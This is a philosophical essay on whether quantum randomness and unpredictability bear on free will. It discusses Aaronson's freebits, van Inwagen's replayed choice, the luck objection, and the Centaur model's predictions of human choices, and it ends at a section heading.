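A qubit is a quantum system with two possible measurement results, such as the silver atom that goes up or down. Anyone who knows its amplitudes can work out the odds from the Born rule. If a physicist prepared the qubit, the settings on the laboratory equipment reveal the amplitudes. But some qubits may have survived from the early universe without leaving any readable trace of their state. Aaronson calls a qubit a freebit if even the most complete possible description of it involves Knightian uncertainty. According to Science News' *Finding a quantum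 way to make free will possible*, freebits would be among the qubits that have never interacted with matter, since any such interaction counts as a measurement. One candidate is a photon of the cosmic microwave background, the light that began to travel freely about 380,000 years after the Big Bang.

A freebit is like a coin from the machine. We could calculate its odds if we knew its amplitudes, but we don't, and the first measurement destroys its original state.

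### Why nobody can copy an unknown state

The no-cloning theorem prevents a physicist from getting around this by copying the freebit many times and measuring the copies.

Suppose a device copies the spin of one atom onto a blank second atom. It turns "up" into "up, up" and "down" into "down, down". The first atom can also be in an equal combination, with an amplitude of about 0.71 for each result. Schrödinger's equation is linear, which means that a combination of two states develops into the same combination of what each would have become separately. The device must therefore produce

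0.71 (up, up) + 0.71 (down, down).

Two genuine copies of the combination would be

0.5 (up, up) + 0.5 (up, down) + 0.5 (down, up) + 0.5 (down, down).

Measurements of the two atoms always agree in the first state but disagree half the time in the second. The device has entangled the atoms instead of copying one onto the other, so no device can copy every state. The theorem allows rough copies. The best possible device turns one unknown qubit into two that would each pass a test for the original state five times in six. The theorem also doesn't limit how often someone can prepare a known state.

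### From a freebit to a decision

For freebits to matter to a choice, the brain has to amplify them until they affect which neurons fire. It is unclear whether quantum events cause any neurons to fire, and Aaronson needs events that depend on a freebit, not only on the thermal motion of molecules, which has well-known statistics. Photons of the microwave background barely penetrate the skin, so they could influence neurons only indirectly.

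If all this happens, no brain scan that left a person unharmed could give even calibrated odds on what they would choose. Odds are calibrated if, among all the choices to which a predictor gives a 70% chance, about 70% are made. If engineers could make ten thousand exact copies of Christian List at breakfast, and about 6,200 of them chose tea, the engineers would know that the original had roughly a 62% chance of choosing it. But exact copies would have to include the freebits, which nobody can clone. A gentle scan that recorded only the neurons and the strengths of their connections would miss the freebits, and a more thorough one would disturb or destroy them.

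The theorem alone doesn't establish this conclusion. A laptop also contains many unknown quantum states, yet anyone can copy its software, because each memory cell holds a clear 0 or 1 whatever its electrons are doing. Aaronson calls this a clean digital abstraction layer. If brains have such a layer, engineers could copy everything that matters to a choice and ignore the rest. Whether brains have one is a question for neuroscience. Aaronson is sceptical of the whole picture but thinks it worth exploring.

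### Can a choice settle the past?

Aaronson's kind of freedom is compatible with determinism. In a Bohmian world, the complete initial state, including the freebits, would fix every later choice, although no one could find out what that state was. The consequence argument would still apply.

Aaronson considers a reply from Hoefer. Schrödinger's equation works equally well in both directions of time, so earlier and later states fix each other. We could then regard the choice as settling what the freebit's state had been all along. The choice can't contradict history, because the freebit left no record of that state. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* explains this in terms of information: a huge range of initial states could have led to the universe we see, and each decision resolves some of the uncertainty about which one was real.

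But resolving uncertainty about a fact is different from bringing the fact about. A geologist who digs up a fossil resolves uncertainty about the past without causing the fossil to be there. Reversible laws apply to a photon hitting a wall as much as to a person choosing a drink, so they give no reason to think the person controls the initial state. Van Inwagen would say that nobody can control that state. Hoefer's reply weakens the intuition behind this view by showing that the laws don't single out one direction of explanation, but an incompatibilist needs a reason to think that the choice explains the initial state, and not the reverse.

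### Freedom and free will

Aaronson separates freedom from free will. By freedom he means the physical property just described, that no knowable facts outside a system determine what it will do or even fix the probabilities. Free will requires more, and he suspects that some of what people mean by it lies outside science. A system could therefore have freedom without having a will.

Aaronson is inclined to think that free will requires freedom in the sense of unpredictability beyond probability. If a machine could in practice give the right odds for everything a person did, he finds it hard to see why we should still speak of free will rather than admit that we understood how the person worked. He calls himself a weak compatibilist, meaning that he thinks free will is compatible with mechanical laws but might not be compatible with such a machine. A strong compatibilist thinks people would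 have free will even if somebody built the machine.

This conflicts only partly with List's view that a predictable choice can be free. Aaronson doesn't require every choice to be unpredictable, and he could agree that List's dislike of alcohol makes his restaurant orders easy to guess. They disagree about a person whose choices are all predictable from a scan. List would say this person has free will as long as the best explanation of their behaviour still refers to intentions and options.

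List has the stronger argument. Suppose the machine seals its prediction in an envelope and List opens it after breakfast. He may find it unnerving to read "tea", but the envelope played no part in his choice, and his reasons for preferring tea would have been the same without it. People often want to be predictable, such as when they arrange to meet a friend. The machine might have succeeded because something bypassed List's reasons, but it might equally have succeeded by tracking them. Aaronson can answer that his condition concerns what physics allows, so nobody loses free will merely because an engineer invents a better scanner. He would then have to explain why the physical possibility of copying List's brain matters to List's control over what he drinks.

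### The weather

Storms also amplify tiny disturbances, some of which may come from freebits. A hurricane would then have the same freedom as a person, and nobody thinks hurricanes have free will.

Aaronson replies in part that free will requires intelligence as well as freedom, and hurricanes lack intelligence. He adds that brains and weather amplify disturbances differently. A brain seems to be balanced between order and chaos. Most changes to its molecules make no difference, but a few push a critical neuron just past its firing threshold, which could alter the rest of a person's life. A butterfly might cause a particular thunderstorm, but it almost certainly won't change how often thunderstorms occur. That would take a large change, such as more carbon dioxide in the air. Forecasters can therefore give reliable odds for the weather even when they can't predict its details.

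The first part of the answer is enough to meet the objection, but it may leave unpredictability with no role, because if intelligence separates people from hurricanes, it is also the natural place to look for control. The second part compares the average frequency of thunderstorms with single events in people's lives. Human averages are stable too, since one neuron in one person won't noticeably change how many people marry each year. And a single hurricane can alter a city's history as permanently as a pulse in one neuron can alter a person's life.

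Other animals' brains presumably amplify small events much as ours do. A reader commenting on Aaronson's blog post about the essay asked about a dog. On Aaronson's definitions, the dog could have freedom, but whether it has free will would depend on the further conditions, which he leaves open.

### The gerbil

In Aaronson's second example, a computer program converses as well as a person and takes its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box beside it. The gerbil amplifies freebits, so nobody can assign reliable probabilities to what the program will write. The whole system is then both intelligent and free in Aaronson's sense, but it seems absurd that the program should get its free will from a gerbil.

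Aaronson replies that the gerbil and the program can be separated. Engineers could copy the program exactly, list what it would write for every possible movement of the gerbil, and replace the animal with some other source of digits without changing how the program works. If his picture is right, a brain has no such boundary, because the processes that make a person unpredictable are the same ones the person thinks with.

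This difference is real, and it explains why the program doesn't seem to gain anything from its gerbil. It also makes the proposal depend on another fact about brains that nobody has established. If neuroscientists found that neurons carry out a computation and that molecular noise only nudges it now and then, people would be in the same position as the program. Even if the two can't be separated, it doesn't follow that the unpredictable part gives the person control. Aaronson has shown how a brain could differ from the program whose photon device an engineer swapped for a formula, but not that this difference makes the brain's owner better able to settle what happens.

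### The initial state

The third objection is to the claim that no reliable odds exist. The early universe was hot, its radiation was very close to thermal equilibrium, and the standard theory assigns probabilities to the states of the photons left over from it. If those probabilities are right, a supposed freebit is just another quantum system with known odds.

Aaronson answers that nobody knows whether the full initial state was a random draw of this kind. The statistics describe huge collections of photons and don't establish the odds for the particular few that might influence a particular brain. The early universe also wasn't random in every respect. Its matter was spread very evenly, which is a very unlikely arrangement given the effects of gravity, and physicists disagree about why it was so even. Since the initial state was special in one respect, we can't simply assume that the rest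 of it followed the standard distribution.

The reply shows that Knightian uncertainty about the initial state is possible, but gives little reason to believe in it. Physicists assume standard probabilities for unobserved details whenever they calculate the behaviour of a gas, and the assumption works extremely well. An exception would have to occur only in the states that affect people's decisions, or at least be undetectable everywhere else. This objection threatens the proposal more than the others do, because if freebits follow the standard probabilities, human choices have definite probabilities too, and by Aaronson's own criterion a person is no freer than a radioactive atom.

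### What would refute the picture

A machine that scanned people harmlessly and gave well-founded odds for whatever they did next would directly refute the picture. Neuroscientists could also refute it without building one, by finding that the brain has a clean digital layer and that everything outside it behaves like noise with known statistics. Another refutation would be finding that freebits never affect neurons, or take far longer to do so than people take to decide.

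No single discovery could confirm the picture in the same way. If engineers tried for a century and failed to build the machine, the reason might be that brains are complicated.

In an appendix, Aaronson describes what the machine would have to do. It may first study a person by any means that leaves them intact. The person then answers a long series of questions, and the machine sets odds for each answer in advance. The person sees these odds only afterwards, so they can't defy them in the way the device with the cards is built to do. The machine succeeds if the answers contain no pattern that better odds would have captured. It doesn't have to be right even most of the time. If it gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, for example, it has succeeded completely, though it can't predict any single toss.

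Calibration alone is too weak a standard for this. Someone who knows only that List drinks tea on 62% of mornings could give tea a 62% chance every day and be perfectly calibrated. But if List always has coffee after a bad night's sleep, the forecaster has missed a pattern that the test would detect.

### How well can anyone predict human choices?

Aaronson reports that when people try to press two keys in a random order, a short program can predict about 70% of their presses, compared with 50% by guessing. Such a program can count which key a person presses after each short sequence. If the person has usually pressed left after right, right, left, the program predicts left the next time that sequence comes up. People fall into these patterns because they are bad at producing random sequences, and in particular they switch keys too often.

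Brain scans have so far added less to prediction than one might expect. In an experiment that Aaronson discusses, researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to predict which of two buttons a person would press several seconds later, and they were right about 60% of the time. This shows that some of what leads to the choice happens early, but the predictions were less accurate than those of the program that looks only at earlier key presses, although the two tasks were different.

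In July 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues published a much broader attempt, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. It introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained on the results of psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The tasks included gambling on slot machines with unknown payouts, memorising lists and sorting objects into categories. They trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, Centaur received the instructions and a record of everything the participant had done so far, then gave a probability for each possible response.

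The team scored the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the participant's actual response, so lower scores are better. A model that always gave two options equal chances would score 0.69.

| Model | Average score | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Models that psychologists designed for particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
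| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The typical probability is a geometric mean, not the share of choices a model gets right. The differences look small but accumulate, so over twenty average choices, Centaur assigns a participant's actual sequence more than ten times the probability that the specialised models do. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them.

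Centaur also worked on some tasks that were not in its training data. When researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61, where lower is better. The team had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data, and there Centaur scored 1.65, which means it typically gave people's actual answers a probability of only 19%, though it still did better than Llama. In a test using economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of people's moves and 35% of an artificial player's.

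These results fall far short of Aaronson's test. Centaur predicts which of a few possible responses a person will choose in a set task, while Aaronson's machine would have to predict a person's answer to any question. Centaur's only information about the individual is their earlier choices in one session. It has no data about their brain, and Binz and colleagues say they would still like to add basic facts such as age and personality. Most of their participants came from Western, educated and fairly rich populations.

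Greater accuracy would not be enough either, because the test depends on what explains the remaining errors. Suppose a predictor gives someone a 64% chance of picking the left-hand slot machine. The same figure could reflect a real chance, like an atom's chance of decaying, or an average over differences that the predictor can't detect. Or, if Aaronson's picture is right, the choice might have no reliable odds at all.

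One of the team's studies shows how easily an undetected pattern can be mistaken for noise. Participants chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team first tried a rule on which people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than earlier theories, but Centaur fitted them better still. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had recommended it. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting ratings and trusting the better experts, and this simple formula fitted the data as well as Centaur. Nobody knows how many of the choices Centaur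 still gets wrong have a similar explanation.

Two later papers, *Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), examine whether a model that predicts behaviour this well also explains how people think. Aaronson's test doesn't require an explanation, only odds that nobody can improve. The explanation matters more for List, and the product study supports him on one point. Participants became more predictable once the researchers understood what the participants were treating as a reason, but that discovery did not reduce their control over their choices.

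## Alice's choice replayed a thousand times

If choices depend on unknown quantum states, the no-cloning theorem stops engineers from making ten thousand exact copies of a person to see how often the copies choose tea. A thought experiment can instead return the whole universe to an earlier state. Van Inwagen published the best-known version in 2000. In it, Alice has to either lie or tell the truth in a difficult situation. She seriously considers both and tells the truth, although nothing beforehand has settled that she will. God then returns the universe a thousand times to exactly the state it was in just before her choice, and we watch from outside as events run forward each time.

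Replaying Alice's choice would be an excellent behavioural test of determinism if anyone could do it. The researchers who recorded tethered flies could keep a fly's surroundings constant, but they could not return its brain to an earlier state. If Alice lied in even one replay, determinism would be false, since the same past and laws would have led to two different futures. In a Bohmian world she would tell the truth every time, because God would have put each particle back in its original position. A thousand truthful replays would not prove determinism, because if Alice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of lying each time, there would still be a 37% chance that she never lied.

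Nobody can replay Alice's choice a thousand times, so van Inwagen assumes that it is undetermined and asks whether she can control such a choice.

### From the replays to a matter of chance

Suppose Alice has a one-half chance of telling the truth. In a thousand replays, we would expect about 500 truths. The typical spread around that number is the square root of 1,000 × ½ × ½, or about 16, so 490 or 515 truths would be unremarkable. As the replays continue, the spread grows more slowly than the number of replays, so the proportion of truths tends towards one-half.

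| Replays | Expected truths | Typical spread | Spread as a share of replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

Van Inwagen imagines that we have watched 726 replays and the next is about to start. He thinks we could not avoid the impression that its result will be due simply to chance. Alice's original choice began from the same state as the replays, so it seems to have been a matter of chance as well. The argument has four steps:

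1. If nothing settles in advance whether Alice will lie, then as the number of replays grows, the proportion of truths will almost certainly settle on a definite value.
2. The best explanation of this is that telling the truth and lying each had a definite objective probability before she chose.
3. If each had such a probability, and neither probability was 1, then it was a matter of chance which of them she did.
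4. Therefore, Alice's act was a matter of chance.

We can conclude that Alice was not free only if we add that nobody controls what is a matter of chance. Van Inwagen does not believe this conclusion. He is convinced that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, so he thinks the argument must contain a mistake. He calls free will a mystery because he can't find the mistake.

### Would the proportion settle?

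Van Inwagen gives no separate argument for the first step. As Buchak points out in *Free Acts and Chance*, he seems to rely on the law of large numbers, by which the proportion of successes in many independent trials will probably be close to the chance of success in each. But the law applies only if every trial has the same definite chance of success. The argument is supposed to show that Alice's choice has such a chance, so van Inwagen can't assume it at the start.

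Buchak describes a series of replays in which the proportion of lies never settles. Alice lies once, then tells the truth 9 times, lies 90 times, tells the truth 900 times, and so on.

| Replays so far | Latest block | Truths so far | Share of truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 lie | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 9 truths | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 lies | 9 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 900 truths | 909 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 lies | 909 | 9% |

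A series of replays could lead observers to think Alice mostly honest after a thousand replays and mostly dishonest after ten thousand. Buchak holds that nothing in van Inwagen's story makes such a series even unlikely.

The series depends heavily on its order, though, and it is hard to see how the order could matter. Each replay starts from the same state, so nothing in Alice's world can record how many came before. If we shuffled the first thousand replays, the 91 lies would almost certainly spread out among the truths, and the share of truths would soon settle near 91%. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone whose probabilities ignore the order of an endless series should be certain that the proportion settles. But his theorem is about the probabilities an observer assigns, so Buchak can answer that we have no reason to prefer one order to another, and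 no reason to assign the orders any probabilities either. Alice's choice would then resemble the next toss from the machine that makes a new coin every time.

Whether this is compatible with physics depends on what a choice is. Buchak draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who points out that the Born rule gives the probability of a result if somebody makes a certain measurement. It doesn't give the probability that they will make it, so quantum theory may not assign a probability to every human act. But conditional probabilities can still cause trouble. Suppose an ion channel in Alice's brain has a one-half chance of opening. If it opens, the chance that she lies is 0.2, and if it stays closed, the chance is 0.6. Her overall chance of lying is then

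½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4.

If free acts have no definite probability, at least one of the numbers on the left does not exist. Buchak concedes that this may be hard to defend for anyone who thinks decisions have ordinary descriptions in terms of particles. Her objection shows that van Inwagen has not proved his first step, but anyone who wants to rely on the objection must explain why the physics of Alice's brain leaves her odds undefined.

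### Reasons that influence a choice

Markus Schlosser thinks libertarians need probabilities anyway. In *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, he argues that a free agent must be able to act rationally, and that an agent's reasons must therefore tend to have more influence when the agent thinks they are stronger. Suppose Alice believes that the case for honesty is much stronger than the case for lying. If her choice is undetermined, her reasons can't guarantee that she will tell the truth. It is difficult to see how they could influence her except by making her more likely to tell it, and they can do that only if there is already some probability that she will.

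The argument also covers people who act against their better judgment. Alice might judge that she ought to lie because of the consequences, but tell the truth because of her upbringing. Her judgment and her inclination would both have influenced her before she chose. Even libertarians who deny that reasons are causes usually accept this kind of influence. Timothy O'Connor, for example, holds that recognising a reason raises an agent's propensity to act on it.

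Schlosser doesn't claim that the probabilities have to be exact. The proportion of replays in which Alice tells the truth might vary between 60% and 80% forever, and that would be enough to show that her reasons favoured honesty. Buchak would be right that the proportion never settles, but Schlosser calls this an empty victory. If a probability of exactly 0.7 threatens Alice's control, a probability of roughly 0.7 threatens it just as much.

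This argument is not conclusive, because someone might still explain how reasons can influence a choice without affecting its probability. Until someone does, libertarians do better to accept that Alice's options have probabilities and deny that this takes away her control.

### From a probability to a lack of control

The dispute is now over the luck objection's claim that an undetermined choice is a mere accident. In *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, Widerker and Schnall report the usual libertarian reply that the objector assumes what they need to prove.

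The objection looks easier to make than it is because "chance" has two meanings. Laura Ekstrom, a libertarian philosopher, has pointed out that a chance event can be one whose probability was less than 1, or one that happens without intention or purpose. Every undetermined choice is a chance event in the first sense. A chance event in the second sense is plainly not a free action, but Alice told the truth on purpose. Objectors therefore have to show that a probability below 1 removes control even when the agent acts intentionally and for reasons.

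Van Inwagen tries to do so with a story about a promise. A friend of a political candidate knows a discreditable fact about him, and the candidate asks the friend to promise not to reveal it. God has told the friend that they have a 43% chance of revealing the fact and a 57% chance of keeping silent. It would be wrong for the friend to promise silence. Van Inwagen thinks people can promise anything they believe they are able to do, and concludes that the friend should not believe they are able to keep silent.

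Christopher Franklin, one of the philosophers Buchak lists as rejecting the step from probability to unfreedom, answers that the story leaves out people's normal ability to make resolutions. The friend might raise the probability of silence to 1 by resolving now to keep silent. The friend in the story is helpless because nothing they do beforehand affects the odds, but an undetermined choice need not be like that.

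Franklin also argues that Alice has both of the abilities van Inwagen doubts. On his account, people have an ability if they exercise it in a large enough range of possible situations where the laws are the same and they are similar enough to how they actually are. Alice tells the truth in about 500 replays and lies in about 500, so she is able to do both. She would lack control if chance came in after her choice, so that half the times she decided to tell the truth, she lied. Franklin places the indeterminism earlier, between her reasons and her choice, so her choice can still guarantee what she says.

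This is a good answer to anyone who pictures Alice waiting to find out what she will do. It also shows that indeterminism does not take away either of her abilities. But the replays also raise a question about control, because someone could be able to do each of two things without having any say in which one they do. If the candidate's friend resolves to keep silent, we can replay that resolution too.

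### Clara and the randomising device

In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo tries to state this problem precisely without the words "chance" or "luck". He requires that a free agent have a power to select between two acts, and that the agent could equally well have exercised it by doing the act not chosen. He then asks what distinguishes an undetermined choice from a result everybody agrees is random.

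Clara stands in front of a machine called the Randomizer. If she turns its key, she accepts a bet, and a quantum process inside the machine lights either a red lamp, which doubles her money, or a white one, which loses it. Each lamp has a one-half chance of lighting, and she has no control over which one does. Clara doesn't know that scientists put a smaller device in her head during a root canal a month ago. When the device works, it scrambles the signals in her brain just before she decides and uses a quantum event to make accepting and declining equally likely. It works only half the time. When it fails, Clara decides in her own way, and by coincidence her chance of turning the key is also one half.

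| | Clara turns the key | Clara leaves the key alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The device fails** | 25% | 25% |
| **The device works** | 25% | 25% |

Shabo imagines watching 1,632 replays in which these four results come up about equally often. When the device works, Clara has no more power over her choice than over the lamps. When it fails, her brain just before the choice is in an equivalent state, with the same two possible next steps and the same odds. Shabo challenges libertarians to say what gives Clara the power to select when the device fails.

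A natural answer is that her own reasons lead to her choice only when the device fails. Shabo accepts this difference but denies that it is enough. Clara has reasons to take the bet and reasons to decline it, and acting on one set doesn't show that she had power over which set she would act on. Saying that she made up her mind doesn't help, because we can still ask whether she had any power over how she made it up.

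Shabo concludes that free will remains a mystery until libertarians explain the difference. He does not claim to have proved that freedom and indeterminism are incompatible. His conclusion is fair, but it matters more than his argument suggests that Clara acts on her reasons. Acting on them gives her a kind of control that she loses when the device scrambles her brain, and many compatibilists would say it is the kind that free will requires. Libertarians can agree that she has this control, but she would have it in a deterministic world too, so they can't use it to explain what indeterminism adds.

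### The agent as the cause

Some libertarians say that Alice herself supplies what is missing. On an event-causal theory, her control over a choice consists in her beliefs, desires and other mental states causing it in the right way. On an agent-causal theory, Alice is a lasting thing with her own power to cause choices, a power we can't reduce to the effects of her mental states. Her reasons may make honesty much more likely, but she decides whether to follow them.

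Buchak suggests that agent-causal theorists could hold that the acts an agent causes have no objective probability. This proposal faces Schlosser's argument about the influence of reasons. The theorists can instead say that the probabilities describe only what Alice's earlier mental states contribute. On this view, Alice herself contributes something further, so if she tells the truth, we should not call her lucky.

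Schlosser considers this a credible answer with a serious drawback. Many things cause events without controlling them. We can understand why Alice has control when her reasons guide what she does, but calling her the cause doesn't explain why causing something amounts to controlling it. He grants that the special power would make the required difference, but objects that the theory simply defines it as a power that does so.

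Van Inwagen aimed his replay argument at agent causation in particular. If the theory is true, Alice herself causes a truth in about 500 replays and a lie in about 500, although everything about her was the same beforehand, including her special power. If agent causation is a basic feature of the world, there may be nothing to explain beyond the fact that she produced each result. But people who already doubted that Alice could control an undetermined choice have little reason to change their minds, because the theory gives a name to the control they doubted without showing how she could have it.

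### Do fixed odds limit an agent as much as a fixed outcome?

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that deterministic laws would rule out free will and that indeterministic laws leave room for it. In his view, physics leaves several futures open, and the organism settles which of them happens. The philosopher Philip Goff accepts the first claim for the sake of argument, but he argues in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* that quantum mechanics doesn't leave the room Mitchell needs, because it fixes the probability of each result.

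In Goff's example, he is about to decide whether to water a plant, and the Born rule gives a 90% chance that his particles will move as they would if he watered it. Of a million exact duplicates of him, about 900,000 would water the plant. That total would typically vary by only about 300, so another million duplicates would give almost the same proportion. Goff argues that if the choice were really up to each duplicate, nobody could predict the total in this way. In his view, objective probabilities constrain people as much as deterministic laws do, and a deterministic law is just one that gives a result a probability of 1.

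That last claim is too strong. A probability of 90% leaves each duplicate two possible futures, while a probability of 1 leaves only one. This difference matters to an incompatibilist who worries that the past allows a single future. A stable total also doesn't show that something outside the duplicates is controlling them. They all like the plant and know it needs water, so we should expect most of them to water it even if they are all free.

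Goff's argument is stronger against a libertarian who gives agents a power that physics does not describe. If the power changes how often the duplicates water the plant, the Born rule gives the wrong odds for them. If it does not, we cannot detect it from the totals, and it must somehow act in each case while keeping exactly to the odds that physics has already set.

Goff's own solution is to interpret the laws of physics as describing what happens when no other causes interfere, a view he takes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. If organisms have causal powers of their own, they can change the odds without breaking any law. He adds that whether they have such powers is a question for neurobiology. But the same solution would work if the laws were deterministic, since laws that cover only cases without interference don't determine what happens when something interferes. Anyone who accepts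 this interpretation therefore doesn't need quantum randomness to make room for free will.

### Potter and Mitchell's defence

Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell answer the luck objection in "Chance, Choice, and Control", a chapter of Potter's *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025). They treat indeterminism as settled, relying on the case Potter and colleagues made against determinism. Their main complaint is that philosophers picture undetermined decisions in ways that don't fit what brains do. They distinguish five versions of the objection.

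| Version | Why the agent seems to lack control | Potter and Mitchell's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive | A random event in the brain causes the choice | Noise is everywhere in the brain, and the organism as a whole limits its effects |
| Objective probabilities | The choice is a random draw from odds that already exist | No such odds exist before the agent deliberates |
| Disappearing agent | The agent's motives leave the choice open, and nothing else settles it | The whole agent compares the motives and settles it |
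| Contrastive | The agent's reasons don't explain why they chose one option rather than the other | The weight the agent gave to each reason explains it |
| Present luck | After the same deliberation, the agent could still have chosen differently | At the last moment, the agent could not have |

In *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, Moore discusses a version of the reductive objection. Nobody controls the physical processes in their own brain, so if one of those processes happens to go one way rather than another, the resulting act seems to be luck. Potter and Mitchell reply that, since the future is open by default, no single random event is the source of the choice. Organisms survive by restricting what their noisy parts can do, much as a computer's program restricts where electrons flow without breaking any law of physics. This kind of control never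 works perfectly, but natural selection could not have favoured it unless it worked reliably.

Potter and Mitchell's answer about probabilities applies to Alice. Alfred Mele has compared an undetermined decision to a tiny roulette wheel in the agent's head, with larger segments for likelier choices. Potter and Mitchell deny that such a wheel exists before someone starts to deliberate, because people face endless new situations and a brain could not store odds for each. People have to construct the options, imagine the results and decide how much each consideration matters. Following the philosopher Robert Nozick, Potter and Mitchell say that people give weights to their reasons as they deliberate, rather than simply discovering existing weights.

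This is a plausible description of deliberation, but it doesn't show that the odds don't exist. A die stores no list of its results, and each still has a chance of one sixth. The models of decision-making that Potter and Mitchell cite actually provide such odds. In the simplest of these models, evidence for two options pushes a running total up or down while noise disturbs it, and the person decides when the total has moved a distance *a* from its starting point in either direction. If the evidence pushes the total up by *v* per second on average, and *s* measures the strength of the noise, the chance of choosing the upper option is

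1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²)).

With *a* = 1, *v* = 0.2 and *s* = 1, this probability is about 0.6 even before the deliberation begins. A real person may change the threshold or reconsider the evidence along the way. A more detailed model would include those changes and could also give odds for the final choice. There may be such odds for a real brain even though nobody could calculate them.

Suppose Alice has thought it over and firmly decided to be honest. Libertarians often say that she is free only if she could still lie at that moment. In discussing present luck, Potter and Mitchell concede to critics that this would be a liability, since a sudden lie would go against everything she had just decided. In their model, the brain settles into a stable state as the decision forms and can't jump instantly to a different one. Alice can change her mind, but that takes time and further thought.

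If Potter and Mitchell are right, the result depends on how far back God takes the universe. If replays start a tenth of a second before Alice speaks, she tells the truth every time. If they start when she first considers lying, her deliberations go differently and she sometimes lies. This removes the sudden irrational lie but moves the luck to an earlier stage. Alice can start from the same state in two replays and give honesty a different weight in each, and we can ask what she contributed to the difference. Potter and Mitchell answer that weighing is something she does throughout, not a single event that happens to her. That makes her the one who deliberated in each replay, but it doesn't explain how she controlled which way the deliberation went.

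### Does an open future add any control?

In *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Clark accepts much of this picture of organisms but denies that it supports libertarianism. He argues that a choice belongs to Alice because we can trace it to her character, desires and deliberation. An ability to do something other than what these led her to do would only separate her from her choice. Potter and Mitchell themselves hold that organisms gain control by restricting small-scale indeterminism. Clark concludes that indeterminism can't make agents more responsible than they would be in a deterministic world.

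Part of his argument assumes what libertarians deny, that controlling a choice requires determining it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971 that a cause need not guarantee its effect, and people do seem to control things they can't guarantee. For example, a good archer controls where the arrow goes even if the wind sometimes spoils a shot.

But adding wind would not improve the archer's control. Suppose Alice wants to be honest, and careful thought gives her more control by reducing her chance of blurting out a lie from 10% to 1%. If she could reduce it to zero, she would have at least as much control as before, and it is hard to find anything she would have lost. Potter and Mitchell can say that if physics fixed every detail, organisms would have no room to influence what happens. Compatibilists reject this because they think an organism can influence events as part of a determined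 process. Even if Potter and Mitchell are right, their argument is only a reason to think that determinism is an obstacle to control, not that the noise itself contributes any, and on this point Clark is right.

### The compatibilist's version of the problem

McKenna (2025) argues that luck is a problem for compatibilists too, although critics often treat it as a difficulty for libertarians alone. Most compatibilists don't say that free will requires determinism, and they would not want to conclude that nobody is free if physicists confirmed a collapse theory. They therefore have to allow that Alice can be free in a world where her choice is undetermined, and the replay argument applies to her there too.

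A compatibilist might answer that Alice is responsive to reasons, meaning that she recognises good reasons and would act differently if she had different ones. McKenna thinks this is not enough to solve the problem. Alice is equally responsive to reasons just before she tells the truth in one replay and just before she lies in another, so her responsiveness can't explain why the replays end differently. McKenna offers compatibilists another solution, but the summary of *Facing the Luck Problem for Compatibilists* describes some of its results as "not altogether satisfying".

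Neil Levy had already argued, in *The luck problem for compatibilists*, that luck at the time of action is a problem for compatibilism even though compatibilism doesn't require indeterminism. In a deterministic world, Alice might tell the truth only because a song on the radio reminds her of her grandmother, who hated lies. The past determined that the song would play just then, but Alice had no control over it. Levy considers this problem less serious in itself than the one luck poses for libertarians, though he thinks it is equally damaging to the compatibilist account as a whole.

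On McKenna's argument, compatibilists can't both use the luck objection against libertarians and say that Alice would be just as free whether or not her choice was determined. They could make determinism a requirement for freedom, as some earlier compatibilists did, but then people couldn't know whether they were free until physicists had established whether determinism is true. Or they could say that Alice is free in an undetermined world because she acts intentionally and for her own reasons, but libertarians can give the same answer to the luck objection. Libertarians still have a further problem, because they have to show that Alice needs an open future to be free, while compatibilists only have to show that an open future doesn't seriously reduce her freedom.

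### Removing an obstacle and supplying control

Suppose incompatibilists are right that a fixed future would rule out free will. Suppose also that a collapse theory is true and that quantum events in Alice's brain affect whether she lies. Quantum randomness would then remove an obstacle to her freedom, because the past would not determine what she did. We can compare her with Beth, who has the same values and thinks the same way but lives in a deterministic world, to see whether randomness would also give Alice control. Alice tells the truth in 900 of a thousand replays, and Beth in all of them.

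Alice has a possible future that Beth doesn't. But Alice's honesty doesn't explain her truthfulness any better than Beth's honesty explains hers, and the hundred lies don't show that Alice has any skill or understanding that Beth lacks. Any control Alice has must come from her ability to weigh reasons and act on them, or from a special power of the kind that agent-causal theorists describe, and randomness provides neither.

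A libertarian can accept this and still hold that indeterminism is necessary. Unlocking a prisoner's door doesn't carry him outside, but he can't leave while it stays locked. On this view, Beth's abilities would amount to free will if her future were open. The position is consistent, but it gives quantum randomness a much smaller role than popular accounts of physics and free will often suggest. A radium atom also has an open future, but it has none of the abilities that free will requires. Proof that Alice's choice was undetermined would therefore be evidence that she controlled it only if we already knew that she had the abilities control requires.

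Openness also has a drawback for Alice, since in a hundred of the replays she acts against the balance of her reasons. The drawback would be smallest if her reasons for lying and for telling the truth seemed equally strong, because neither choice would then go against that balance. The libertarians Robert Kane and Mark Balaguer build their theories on decisions of this kind.

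## A tie between equal reasons, broken at random

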